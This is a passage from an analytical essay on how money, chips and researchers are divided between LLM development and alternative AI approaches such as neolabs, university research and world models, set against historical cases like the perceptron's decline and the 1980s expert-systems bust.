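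Only about a quarter of the $14 billion has clearly gone to alternatives. More than half is in SSI, a secretive company, so any estimate of how much investors spend on alternatives depends on what one assumes about SSI.

Totals for the whole category are even less useful. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40 neolabs that have raised $40 billion, while Rojas gives a narrower count of 29 with $23 billion. Etzioni's twelve have raised about $30 billion, but more than half of that went to Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus. He says all twelve argue in some form that scaling LLMs won't be enough, but the remedies he lists include new chips and systems of agents, which LLM developers could also use. Labels may become even less informative. In March, AMI's chief executive predicted that within six months "every company will call itself a world model".

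Radical Ventures estimates that neolabs pursuing general intelligence have raised $15 billion, against nearly $400 billion for the frontier laboratories, a ratio of about 1 to 27. The firm invests in several neolabs and so has a reason to present them as an important new category, but its figures show how little they have raised by comparison. The $15 billion also includes groups that left frontier laboratories to do fairly similar work. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would spend the $3.7 billion in the table's first row in about five weeks, though much of its computing serves customers.

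The same sums look large compared with the past. By Radical Ventures' count, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion between OpenAI's founding in 2015 and the release of ChatGPT. The six start-ups in the first row have already raised about 70% as much. Computation is also far cheaper now. Greenblatt used a price of about $200,000 for as much computation as GPT-3 took. At that price, AMI could buy about 2,500 runs of that size with half its money.

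This is strong evidence that start-up funding for alternatives has grown in absolute terms. Research on alternatives may not have grown by the same amount, because some of the start-ups continue work that a large company used to pay for. Silver spent thirteen years at DeepMind and LeCun twelve at Meta. More than 40 neolab founders came from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier laboratories in Radical Ventures' comparison combined. When a team leaves to continue the same research elsewhere, start-up funding figures include all the money the new company raises but don't show whether the team's old project shrank or closed.

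### What the headline sums can buy

The Financial Times has cautioned that investors may pay an announced sum in stages. Etzioni says neolab investors instead hand over the money in one large round on the strength of the founders' reputations, unlike biotechnology investors, who release money as a drug passes each test. Terms probably differ between companies. If a start-up announces $1 billion but receives $250 million now and the rest only if it produces results, it can plan only a quarter of the research that the announcement suggests. It also has an incentive to choose experiments that will impress its investors soon, the same pressure that drives researchers towards LLMs.

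Paying in stages has an advantage too, since money can move away from an idea that fails. Etzioni thinks most of the twelve companies will return nothing. He cites a study of 319 biotechnology companies that went public between 1997 and 2016. More than half failed, but the group still created over $100 billion in shareholder value. Investors can do well despite many failures, and so can a field looking for a breakthrough, as long as the companies are trying different things.

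Little of the money pays for additional researchers. Discovery Loop has raised about $28 million for each of the 43 people on its founding team. Well over half of a typical neolab's spending goes to compute, and Radical Ventures thinks neolabs are limited more by guaranteed access to chips over several years than by capital. Nvidia, which supplies most of those chips, invests in more of these companies than any venture firm and holds stakes in nine of Etzioni's twelve. Part of Nvidia's investment comes back as chip sales, and it has less to gain from a method that runs poorly on its products.

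The shortage of chips may be easing. In early December 2026, server sellers were unloading stock and chip rental prices were falling, according to a report by The Information summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Amit Jain, head of the start-up Luma AI, called this a "welcome correction" for neolabs. Cheaper rental most helps groups without long contracts, including many small groups with unusual ideas.

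A neolab can also lose its independence. In September 2026 World Labs agreed to join AMD (World Labs, 2026). Li would become the chip maker's chief scientist, and her co-founders would continue to lead the team. The companies expected to complete the deal by the end of the year. Microsoft made a similar move in 2024, when it hired Inflection AI's team and licensed its technology. Radical Ventures expects that most neolabs will ordinarily be absorbed by larger companies. The research can survive such a move, and AMD may give World Labs more chips than it could have bought, but the team would then depend on the priorities of a company that sells hardware to LLM developers.

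### Alternatives inside the large companies

The large companies also research alternatives. At the start of 2025 DeepMind announced plans for very large models that simulate the world. It has since built Genie 3, which turns a written description into a scene that a person or an AI agent can move around in for a few minutes. Meta hired the researcher who led DeepMind's effort, and Microsoft is working on models that generate video game environments. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs for AI models.

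These companies don't publish research budgets by approach, so outsiders can't add this work to the table. It could easily be larger than everything the neolabs do. Alphabet, which owns Google and DeepMind, plans up to $205 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. If it spent 1% of that on world models, that would be about $2 billion, twice what AMI has raised in total. Some of the work has commercial purposes, such as making video or training self-driving cars, and would continue even if nobody expected a breakthrough from it.

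Hassabis's estimate of a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are missing suggests why a lab that is doing well with LLMs would fund other research. In the earlier example with a hundred teams, suppose approach A has a 50% chance of being viable and B keeps its 30%. Putting all the teams on A gives a 50% chance of success, and moving ten of them to B raises it to 63%. But Hassabis thinks the existing methods might reach AGI "with some innovation", and the missing ideas could turn out to be additions to an LLM, so his estimate doesn't mean that LLMs have even odds of being a dead end. Someone who shares his estimate could reasonably put nearly every team on LLMs and ask a few of them to look for the additions.

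Shazeer's appointment is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI clearly takes the possibility of a better design than the transformer seriously, since it is paying one of the transformer's inventors to look for one. But a new design can still be a language model. Some start-ups, for instance, use diffusion, the method behind image generators, to write a whole block of text at once and then refine it. This replaces the word-by-word generation of LLMs, but the data and purpose stay much the same.

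Large companies also invest in outside labs. Alphabet, Google or their investment arm GV has backed at least six neolabs: SSI, Ineffable, Discovery Loop, Flapping Airplanes, Recursive Superintelligence and Humans&. These investments give Alphabet a stake in the results without dividing its own teams' attention. They also weaken the idea that concentration inside a company leaves the alternatives without money, since profits from the leading approach fund some of its rivals. The founders still had to leave to get this support, though, and raising a billion dollars that way takes an exceptional reputation, which a junior researcher with an equally good idea probably lacks.

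### Universities and the compute divide

Universities have traditionally given such people a place to work. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied how the rise of deep learning affected universities, using 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. They treated the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest as a turning point. The winning program, AlexNet, ran on graphics processors, and few people had expected such chips to matter so much. AI conferences changed quickly afterwards, while conferences on subjects such as software engineering changed much less. Ahmed and Wahed used these other conferences to estimate how many papers each kind of institution would have published at an AI conference if deep learning had not taken off.

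The largest technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201st to 300th published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301st to 500th published five fewer. Ahmed and Wahed called the gap between large companies and lower-ranked universities the "compute divide" and attributed part of it to unequal access to chips. They found from the terms in each group's papers that the technology companies concentrated most on deep learning.

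The study compares universities' output with what it would otherwise have been, so "14 fewer" need not mean that output fell from one year to the next. Chips are only one possible cause. Well-known universities also attract better-known staff and more company partners, and would have had an advantage in any suddenly fashionable subject. The study's main limitation for the question of alternatives is that it counts all AI papers together, so a lower-ranked university adds to the shortfall whether it failed to get a deep learning paper accepted or gave up on a rival approach.

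Companies also draw people out of universities. Ahmed and Wahed cite Gofman and Jin's count of 180 professors whom large companies recruited from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. That is only about twelve a year, but a professor who leaves also stops training doctoral students. New graduates are a much larger group. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) quotes an estimate that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to companies. He compares this with 40% at a synthetic biology laboratory with strong industrial ties.

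Pay explains much of this movement. Some AI scientists were earning millions of dollars a year by 2018, according to press reports that Ahmed and Wahed cite. The pay gap now affects well-funded start-ups too, and Radical Ventures warns that struggling neolabs may lose staff to established companies that offer ten times the pay. A university department could not compete with such an offer, and a public funder that tried to match it would have to spend the pay of ten researchers on one.

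High pay does not by itself reduce the total amount of research. If the number of able researchers were fixed, high pay would only move them between employers, and alternatives to LLMs would lose roughly what LLMs gained. Over several years, it also draws students and scientists from other subjects into AI, and some of them may end up working on alternatives. The estimates of recruitment and pay show that universities have to pay more to hire researchers, but they don't measure how much research was lost.

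Houssard examined whether academics who remain at universities have begun to work like company researchers. He studied 9,253 papers with publicly available code in four areas: computer vision, language, programs that sort data into categories, and expert systems, which use hand-written rules. Papers by academics alone were still the largest group and differed clearly from those with company authors. Teams of academics and company researchers chose questions more like the ones companies study, and their papers and code were more successful.

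The mixed teams' success gives academics a reason to work with companies and adopt their interests, though the teams may also succeed because companies can choose partners who are already doing well. Many academics still work without companies. Klinger and colleagues found that company papers were less varied than academic ones and that academics did more work outside deep learning. If that still holds, a researcher who moves to a company or joins one of its projects is more likely to leave an unusual subject than to take one up.

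Cheaper access to chips would help only some of this research. Ahmed and Wahed recommended a "national research cloud", a public stock of computing power that any academic could use, and the United States began a similar pilot programme in 2024. By Barnett's figures, eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of the methods in his catalogue, so a stock of a thousand could supply 125 groups. If his trend continues, a typical new method in 2028 will need the whole thousand.

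A public programme therefore has to choose between many small tests and a few large ones. Researchers who want to improve the latest LLMs need large experiments, and companies already run those. Money for small tests achieves more with unfamiliar approaches, whose inventors can learn a lot from eight chips. A programme could reserve some of its chips for the few approaches that keep improving as they are scaled up, since their inventors would otherwise have to find an investor just when costs rise most.

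### Money for other fields

The growth of AI may also take resources from unrelated fields. The clearest measurements are of venture capital, the money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares. AI companies received $258.7 billion of the $427.1 billion invested worldwide in 2025, or 61%, up from 30% in 2022, according to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026).

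Other fields' share of investment fell from 70% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, and they almost certainly got far less money in absolute terms too. They received $168.4 billion in 2025, which is a drop if the 2022 total was above about $241 billion. Commercial trackers such as Crunchbase put that total above $400 billion.

Investors might have left other fields even if ChatGPT had never appeared, because venture funding of every kind boomed in 2021, when interest rates were very low, and shrank as rates rose over the next two years. Some of the change also comes from how companies are classified. A company that designs drugs with a neural network can call itself an AI company or a biotechnology company, and since 2022 it has had a strong reason to choose AI. Its funding would then count as AI rather than biotechnology, even if its work hadn't changed.

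Venture capital is also not a measure of research. A biotechnology company that raises less of it may cancel a project, or may get the money from a large drug company or a government instead. Finding out whether AI had reduced research in another field would require counting that field's projects, staff or results and comparing them with an estimate of what they would have been without the AI boom, much as Ahmed and Wahed did for universities.

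Most of the $258.7 billion did not pay for new AI methods. Companies that provide computing infrastructure and hosting received $109.3 billion of it. Deals of more than $100 million made up about 73% of the total, leaving roughly $70 billion for smaller ones. The OECD also finds that early-stage investment in AI companies has declined since 2023 relative to all funding rounds, possibly because investors are favoring very large deals. Unreasonable Labs and Arlequin, which raised $13.5 million and $32 million, compete for that smaller share. Although investors are spending more on AI than ever, a researcher with an unfamiliar method and no famous name may therefore find money harder to get than the billion-dollar rounds suggest.

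## How resources have moved when an approach stalled

Investors and laboratories have made these choices while LLMs kept improving, but the arguments for and against concentration also depend on what would happen if LLMs stopped improving. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that leading laboratories won't risk a new approach while scaling still works, but that they already have several proposals for one. If scaling stopped working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try these out, after which scaling would resume from where it left off. Critics of concentration expect a long delay, or a collapse of funding for every approach at once. The leading approach in AI has changed several times, and the record gives some support to each view.

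### The decline of neural networks in the 1960s

In July 1958 the US Navy announced Rosenblatt's perceptron at a press conference in Washington. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected such machines to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence. Neural network research later declined. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved and found that most of the decline came before Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Their book proved that the machine could not do some very simple things. In the popular account, by contrast, the exaggerated claims provoked a backlash, and funders moved their money to symbolic AI, which works with hand-written rules and logic, after the book appeared.

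The perceptron's limits were public by 1962. Rosenblatt's first machine had a single layer of adjustable connections. A simple version has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies them by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results and fires if the sum is above a threshold *t*. To fire when only one input is on, it needs *w*₁ and *w*₂ each to be larger than *t*. To not fire when both are off, it needs *t* to be at least 0. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also larger than *t*, so it fires when both are on. No choice of weights makes it fire for "one or the other, but not both". A review article used this example in 1961, and a year later Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen problems that perceptrons had yet to overcome.

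An extra unit between the inputs and the output removes this limit. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and then blocks the output. Researchers knew this too, but they had no reliable way to train a network with more than one adjustable layer. Bernard Widrow at Stanford found a procedure that worked for a network of four units, but he could not show that it would work in general. By the mid-1960s he was successfully applying his single-layer method to antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966. Of the three main American groups, only Rosenblatt's was still working on neural networks when *Perceptrons* appeared.

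The proofs in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* covered only single-layer machines. They offered an "intuitive judgement" that work on networks with more layers would lead nowhere. Many readers still took the book as proof against all neural networks. It probably kept people out of the field in the 1970s, though it had not caused the earlier decline.

Funding was already very uneven. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), provided about 75% of US funding for AI in the ten years from 1964 and concentrated it on a few centres of symbolic AI. Rosenblatt depended on the Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff, an official there, remembered having $40,000 or $50,000 to give when ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. He told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had already failed to raise more money well before 1969. But a colleague of Rosenblatt's at Cornell remembered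 him receiving hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, passed in 1969, restricted military money to research with a direct military use. The larger figure may include money for Rosenblatt's work on memory in rats and on detecting planets.

The SRI group's history is close to what Alexander predicts, because the group found a well-funded alternative almost as soon as its neural network approach stalled. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), SRI's AI centre emerged in 1966 under Charles Rosen, who had led the neural network work. It became one of the main centres of AI research and built Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its own actions.

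The alternative to neural networks was symbolic AI, and the field took about twenty years to come back. Few of the people who revived neural networks were AI researchers returning to an old idea. By one count that Olazaran cites, the number of neural network researchers rose from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. In a 1990 survey, three quarters of respondents had entered the field since 1984, and more than half had come from electrical engineering or the physical sciences. At a neural network conference in 1986, nobody recognised Widrow until he introduced himself, after a speaker remarked that Widrow had done the same thing in 1963.

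### The expert systems boom and bust

Symbolic AI had its own boom in the 1980s, based on rule-following programs called expert systems. One of the best known worked out how to configure Digital Equipment Corporation's minicomputers. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment at around $1 billion in 1985. US federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council.

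Much of the federal money came through Strategic Computing, a DARPA programme that began in 1983. It eventually cost just over $1 billion, according to an estimate in Times Higher Education's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004). *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that the programme raised the annual budget for one group of AI projects from $14 million to $44 million. One observer thought the manager risked having more money than the available scientists could use. DARPA wanted a general-purpose expert system that could handle 30,000 rules and apply 12,000 a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied at most 100 a second.

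DARPA hedged by giving this task to two Californian start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. Both had grown out of the work of the Stanford professor Edward Feigenbaum and had similar plans, so the second contract protected DARPA against a badly run company but not against a flaw in the approach. Neither company delivered. Teknowledge could not get the parts of its system to work together, and IntelliCorp's research collapsed after its lead scientist left in 1987 to look for more stable funding.

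The approach had problems that faster computers couldn't fix. Engineers had to extract each rule from a human expert and revise it whenever the facts or the business changed. The systems became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered, and they could not learn. A general-purpose product was of little use to a company that needed knowledge about its own business, because gathering that knowledge was most of the cost.

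In September 1987 the mathematician Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office. He thought the agency should look for technologies that were already advancing and back those, like a surfer catching a wave rather than a swimmer struggling against the current. He believed AI was possible, but that the field lacked the necessary ideas and nobody could create an idea "by a crash program". When researchers at Carnegie Mellon showed him three years of measured progress in speech, driving and language, he replied that he saw no new ideas.

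Roland and Shiman report that Schwartz's office at DARPA cut spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989. Spending on expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. But Schwartz also gave more money to speech recognition and started new work on neural networks and machine learning. He favoured parallel computers, which he thought were the most promising technology. Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director of research, later restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991.

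Speech recognition had already recovered from a worse cut: by 1976, DARPA had withdrawn all support because progress was too slow. Within three years, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT found that speech sounds were much easier to analyse than expected. During the 1980s the field turned to statistical methods that estimate which words are most likely to produce a given sound and to follow one another. By the end of Strategic Computing, systems could recognise 10,000 words from any speaker, exceeding the original targets. In this case, a new approach appeared within about a decade despite the lost funding.

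The bust was much harder on companies. Manufacturers had built special workstations for LISP, the main programming language for AI, but the market for them collapsed when general-purpose machines from companies such as Sun offered more for less money. Senator describes a period when research funding also dried up and proposals avoided the term "AI", using words such as "decision support" instead. The DARPA budget that included basic AI research fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, according to the National Research Council.

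Expert systems survived, mostly as parts of other software. Database companies such as Oracle added rule processing to their products. In 1997 more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use, and the North American market was worth about $250 million a year. The United States issued about 100 AI-related patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, though changes in what the patent office would accept explain some of the increase.

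Researchers tried other proposals quickly. By 1990 the main AAAI conference was full of papers on case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. Many applications found the old problem but did not adapt its solution. Case-based reasoning had some uses, but it did not restart progress towards general intelligence. A field may well be able to choose its next approach in the few months of confusion that Alexander describes, but it can choose the wrong one.

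The bust hurt some approaches more than others, and interest in neural networks was reviving at the same time. A conference on neural networks drew 1,500 people in 1987, and its successor drew 2,200 in 1988. In 1988 supporters of the revival proposed an eight-year DARPA programme costing $390 million, or about $49 million a year, but DARPA approved only $33 million over 28 months, about $14 million a year. A trade journalist whom Olazaran quotes attributed DARPA's caution to the $500 million it had already spent on AI over the previous decade. If he was right, disappointment with symbolic AI reduced funding for neural networks, its main rival.

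### Neural networks in the lean years

Small amounts of money kept neural network research going in the 1970s. A few researchers, such as Stephen Grossberg, continued to work on it individually. Widrow's training rule remained in use in signal processing, where he and his colleagues could get funding without defending a theory of intelligence.

By 1989 most of the large US science funders had neural network programmes, and European governments had started their own. About 300 companies sold neural network products by the end of 1990. Interest faded again later in the 1990s, when other statistical methods often did as well on the small datasets then available and were easier to analyse. LeCun spent much of this period at AT&T's research laboratories, where he and his colleagues developed networks that banks used to read handwritten cheques.

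The best-known patient funder was the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). In 2004 it started a programme under Geoffrey Hinton for a small group of researchers, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. By most accounts the programme's budget was a few hundred thousand dollars a year, which would total a few million by 2012. Discovery Loop has raised several times that total for each member of its founding team. CIFAR's money mainly helped researchers meet and exchange ideas, while universities and ordinary grants paid for most of their salaries and equipment. Two of Hinton's students in Toronto developed AlexNet with him.

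### Did lack of money delay deep learning?

Lack of money and people probably delayed backpropagation, the training method that researchers had needed since the early 1960s. It starts from the error in the network's answer and works back through the layers, using ordinary calculus to find how much a small change to each connection's weight would reduce the error. This requires units whose output changes smoothly. A perceptron's unit is either on or off, so a small change in a weight usually has no measurable effect.

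Paul Werbos described backpropagation for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it became widely known only in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published it. A larger field might have noticed Werbos's work sooner, or found the method in the 1960s, when several groups were looking for it. Researchers in symbolic AI also had much better access to computers than those working on neural networks. The SRI group, for example, got a computer for its simulations only in 1964, two years before it gave up on neural networks.

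But once researchers had the method, a surge of people and money after 1986 did not produce deep learning, and another 26 years passed before AlexNet. That delay is the best evidence that something else was missing, and computing power is the obvious candidate. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two graphics cards and very roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The table shows how long the same number of operations would have taken on earlier machines, using speeds from Roland and Shiman for the IBM 7090 and the Connection Machine.

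| Machine | Period | Operations per second | Time for AlexNet's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 7090 | Early 1960s | Up to 100,000 | At least 160,000 years |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | 1988 | 2–10 billion | 1.6–8 years |
| ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of its day | 1997 | 1 trillion | 6 days |
| Two graphics cards for video games | 2012 | About 1 trillion in practice | 5–6 days |

No amount of funding would have let Rosenblatt train such a network. Marshall Yovits, who had funded him at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time, and that he was not sure what Rosenblatt would have done with more money. Denicoff also doubted that more money would have changed the outcome. His rule of thumb was that a research programme makes 80 or 90% of its progress in the first few years, and the rest is slow and difficult.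 Both men had helped to decide Rosenblatt's funding, so they had some reason to play down its importance.

A commenter on the forum post *The Perceptron Controversy* writes that special hardware would have been far too expensive, because early computers kept costs down by reusing one small set of circuits.

The table also shows that money and better chips are partly interchangeable. From about 1997, a rich enough sponsor could have trained AlexNet on a supercomputer that cost tens of millions of dollars. Nobody would have had much reason to try, since developing a network takes many failed runs and the supercomputers were needed for other work. By 2012, two students could do those runs on graphics cards that cost about $500 each.

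The data would have been harder to buy. AlexNet learned from about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, taken from the ImageNet collection. ImageNet's creators found the pictures on the internet and paid people online to label them, which was hardly possible before the 2000s. Smaller tasks, such as reading handwritten digits, which LeCun's network could do, needed much less data. With steadier support, a network like his might have appeared several years earlier.

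More support would probably have brought backpropagation forward by up to a decade or two, but AlexNet by only a few years unless somebody had been willing to spend enormous sums. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, reaches a similar conclusion about Strategic Computing. It attributes the program's mixed results partly to premature goals.

Computing power is now abundant, so a successor to LLMs that mainly needs compute should arrive much faster than deep learning did. A lack of data or a missing idea could still delay it, as a shortage of suitable video is delaying world models.

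### From the transformer to ChatGPT

The transformer is a better test of how fast companies can develop a new approach once they have it. Google researchers published the design in June 2017. OpenAI released GPT-1 a year later, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3, which was more than a thousand times the size of GPT-1, in mid-2020. It then spent two and a half years improving its training data, using people's ratings to train models to follow instructions, and turning the result into ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

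Scaling up therefore took a little over half of the time between the paper and ChatGPT. Existing data centres could shorten that part greatly. At the speed assumed earlier, a hundred thousand H100s could train GPT-3 in about two hours. The rest would shrink much less, because researchers would still have to work out how to make a new kind of system useful, and they might need different methods from those used for LLMs.

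In the first part, OpenAI had to wait for chips, but it also had to collect text, write software to divide a model among many machines, and learn which settings worked at each size. Researchers also had to persuade their managers that the next model was worth its cost. A laboratory with a new approach would have to do the same, though coding agents could help with the software. It would also have to compete with today's LLMs rather than those of 2020. A run as large as Grok 4's would take nearly five months on 100,000 H100s, so two failed attempts at that size would take most of a year.

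Google's experience supports Alexander's view less. Transformer describes the company as "all-in" on reinforcement learning before 2017. Google invented the transformer architecture and had plenty of chips, yet OpenAI was the first to turn it into a mass-market product. Google then merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023 and released Gemini, its answer to OpenAI's GPT-4, that December. Google took about a year to change course after ChatGPT had shown that doing so was worthwhile, but ChatGPT itself came more than five years after the transformer paper.

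Google used transformers in its search engine from 2019 and had trained a language model larger than GPT-3 by early 2022, but it hesitated to release a chatbot. The delay was therefore partly about products and reputation. Reinforcement learning had not stalled, so Google also had less reason to change than a laboratory would if scaling stalled. Even so, a company can have the right proposal for years without knowing it is right.

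Google also kept its reinforcement learning team, whose methods later became useful for training LLMs. The closest example of the quick switch that Alexander predicts came from combining reinforcement learning with LLMs. In late 2024, press reports said that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains than labs had hoped. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model that September, and other labs had their own within months. Epoch AI's index of model capability began to rise much faster around the same time.

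When laboratories adopted step-by-step reasoning, they kept their models, data and most of their software, and added a new stage of training. They could keep much less if a new approach used a different kind of network or learned from different data. The record supports a delay of months for an advance like step-by-step reasoning and suggests a delay of years for a larger change, even with the hardware already in place.

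### What would help or slow a switch today

The LISP machines show the risk of specialised hardware, but other machines from the 1980s were easier to reuse. DARPA funded the first Connection Machine for symbolic AI. By 1987 the agency's managers realised that such parallel computers would also be good at numerical work, and the next model had better processors for it. Today's AI chips are closer in this respect to the Connection Machine than to a LISP machine, because most proposed alternatives to LLMs are also neural networks.

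Chips lose value quickly, however. If they kept improving at their recent rate through a three-year stall, new chips would offer about 3.3 times as much performance per dollar as those bought at the start. The old chips would still run, but they might not be worth the electricity they use. The field could therefore reuse almost everything paid for during the LLM boom if it switched approaches quickly, but it would have to pay for much of it again if the switch were slow.

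Unpublished ideas would mainly help the companies that hold them. OpenAI or DeepMind might find a successor to a stalled approach in its own files within months, as Alexander expects, while everyone else would start from published work. Secrecy does more damage if a company fails or drops a project. The speaker in 1986 knew about Widrow's earlier work because Widrow had published it. If a laboratory closes today, its researchers can take what they remember to another employer, as far as their contracts allow, but the records of what they tried may disappear.

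A laboratory also has to stay solvent while it looks for a new approach. Debt and long contracts for computing power make this harder, because the payments continue whether or not the models improve. Suppose a laboratory earns $50 billion a year, owes $40 billion of that for data centres and chips, and spends the other $10 billion on research. If its revenue falls by 20%, it has nothing left for research. A laboratory with the same revenue but only $10 billion of fixed payments could keep its research budget. Anthropic's huge compute commitments will help if it needs to scale up a new approach quickly, but they will put it in danger if finding one takes several years.

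Investors can also pull back from an approach that hasn't stalled. LLMs were still improving in the autumn of 2026 when shares in AI companies fell sharply. The Nasdaq Composite, a US index with many technology companies, lost 5.5% on November 5 (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, November 2026). Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and political resistance to data centres (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, November 2026). Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, December 2026).

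The fall in share prices has not yet cut off money for research. Two weeks after the worst day, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). Discovery Loop also closed its funding round in December. But share prices can fall for months before companies change their plans, and a fall that coincided with a technical stall would be much harder to ignore.

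Senator thinks the LLM boom could end in one of three ways. It might turn out to be justified, as the internet boom eventually did. It might deflate slowly as people learn what LLMs are good for, which would leave room for new ideas. Or disappointment might lead to another AI winter, in which both research and business lose funding. He also worries that a company could rush out a dangerous product and cause a disaster, after which governments would impose broad restrictions and funders would withdraw. This could hurt approaches that had nothing to do with the disaster.

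Past AI winters hit some groups harder than others. After the Mansfield Amendment, DARPA asked its researchers for more reports and more practical results, but funding for the established centres at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell, according to the National Research Council. SRI, which depended heavily on robotics, lost more when DARPA later moved money out of that field. Most neolabs depend on a single project, as SRI did.

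Nvidia and Alphabet, which earn much of their money from the AI boom, have also invested in many of the start-ups developing alternatives to LLMs. If LLMs disappointed investors, both companies would have less to spend on these alternatives just when they became more important. Start-ups that had already received their money could outlast a short bust, and might find chips and researchers cheaper, but those funded in stages would need their next payment when investors were least willing to make it.
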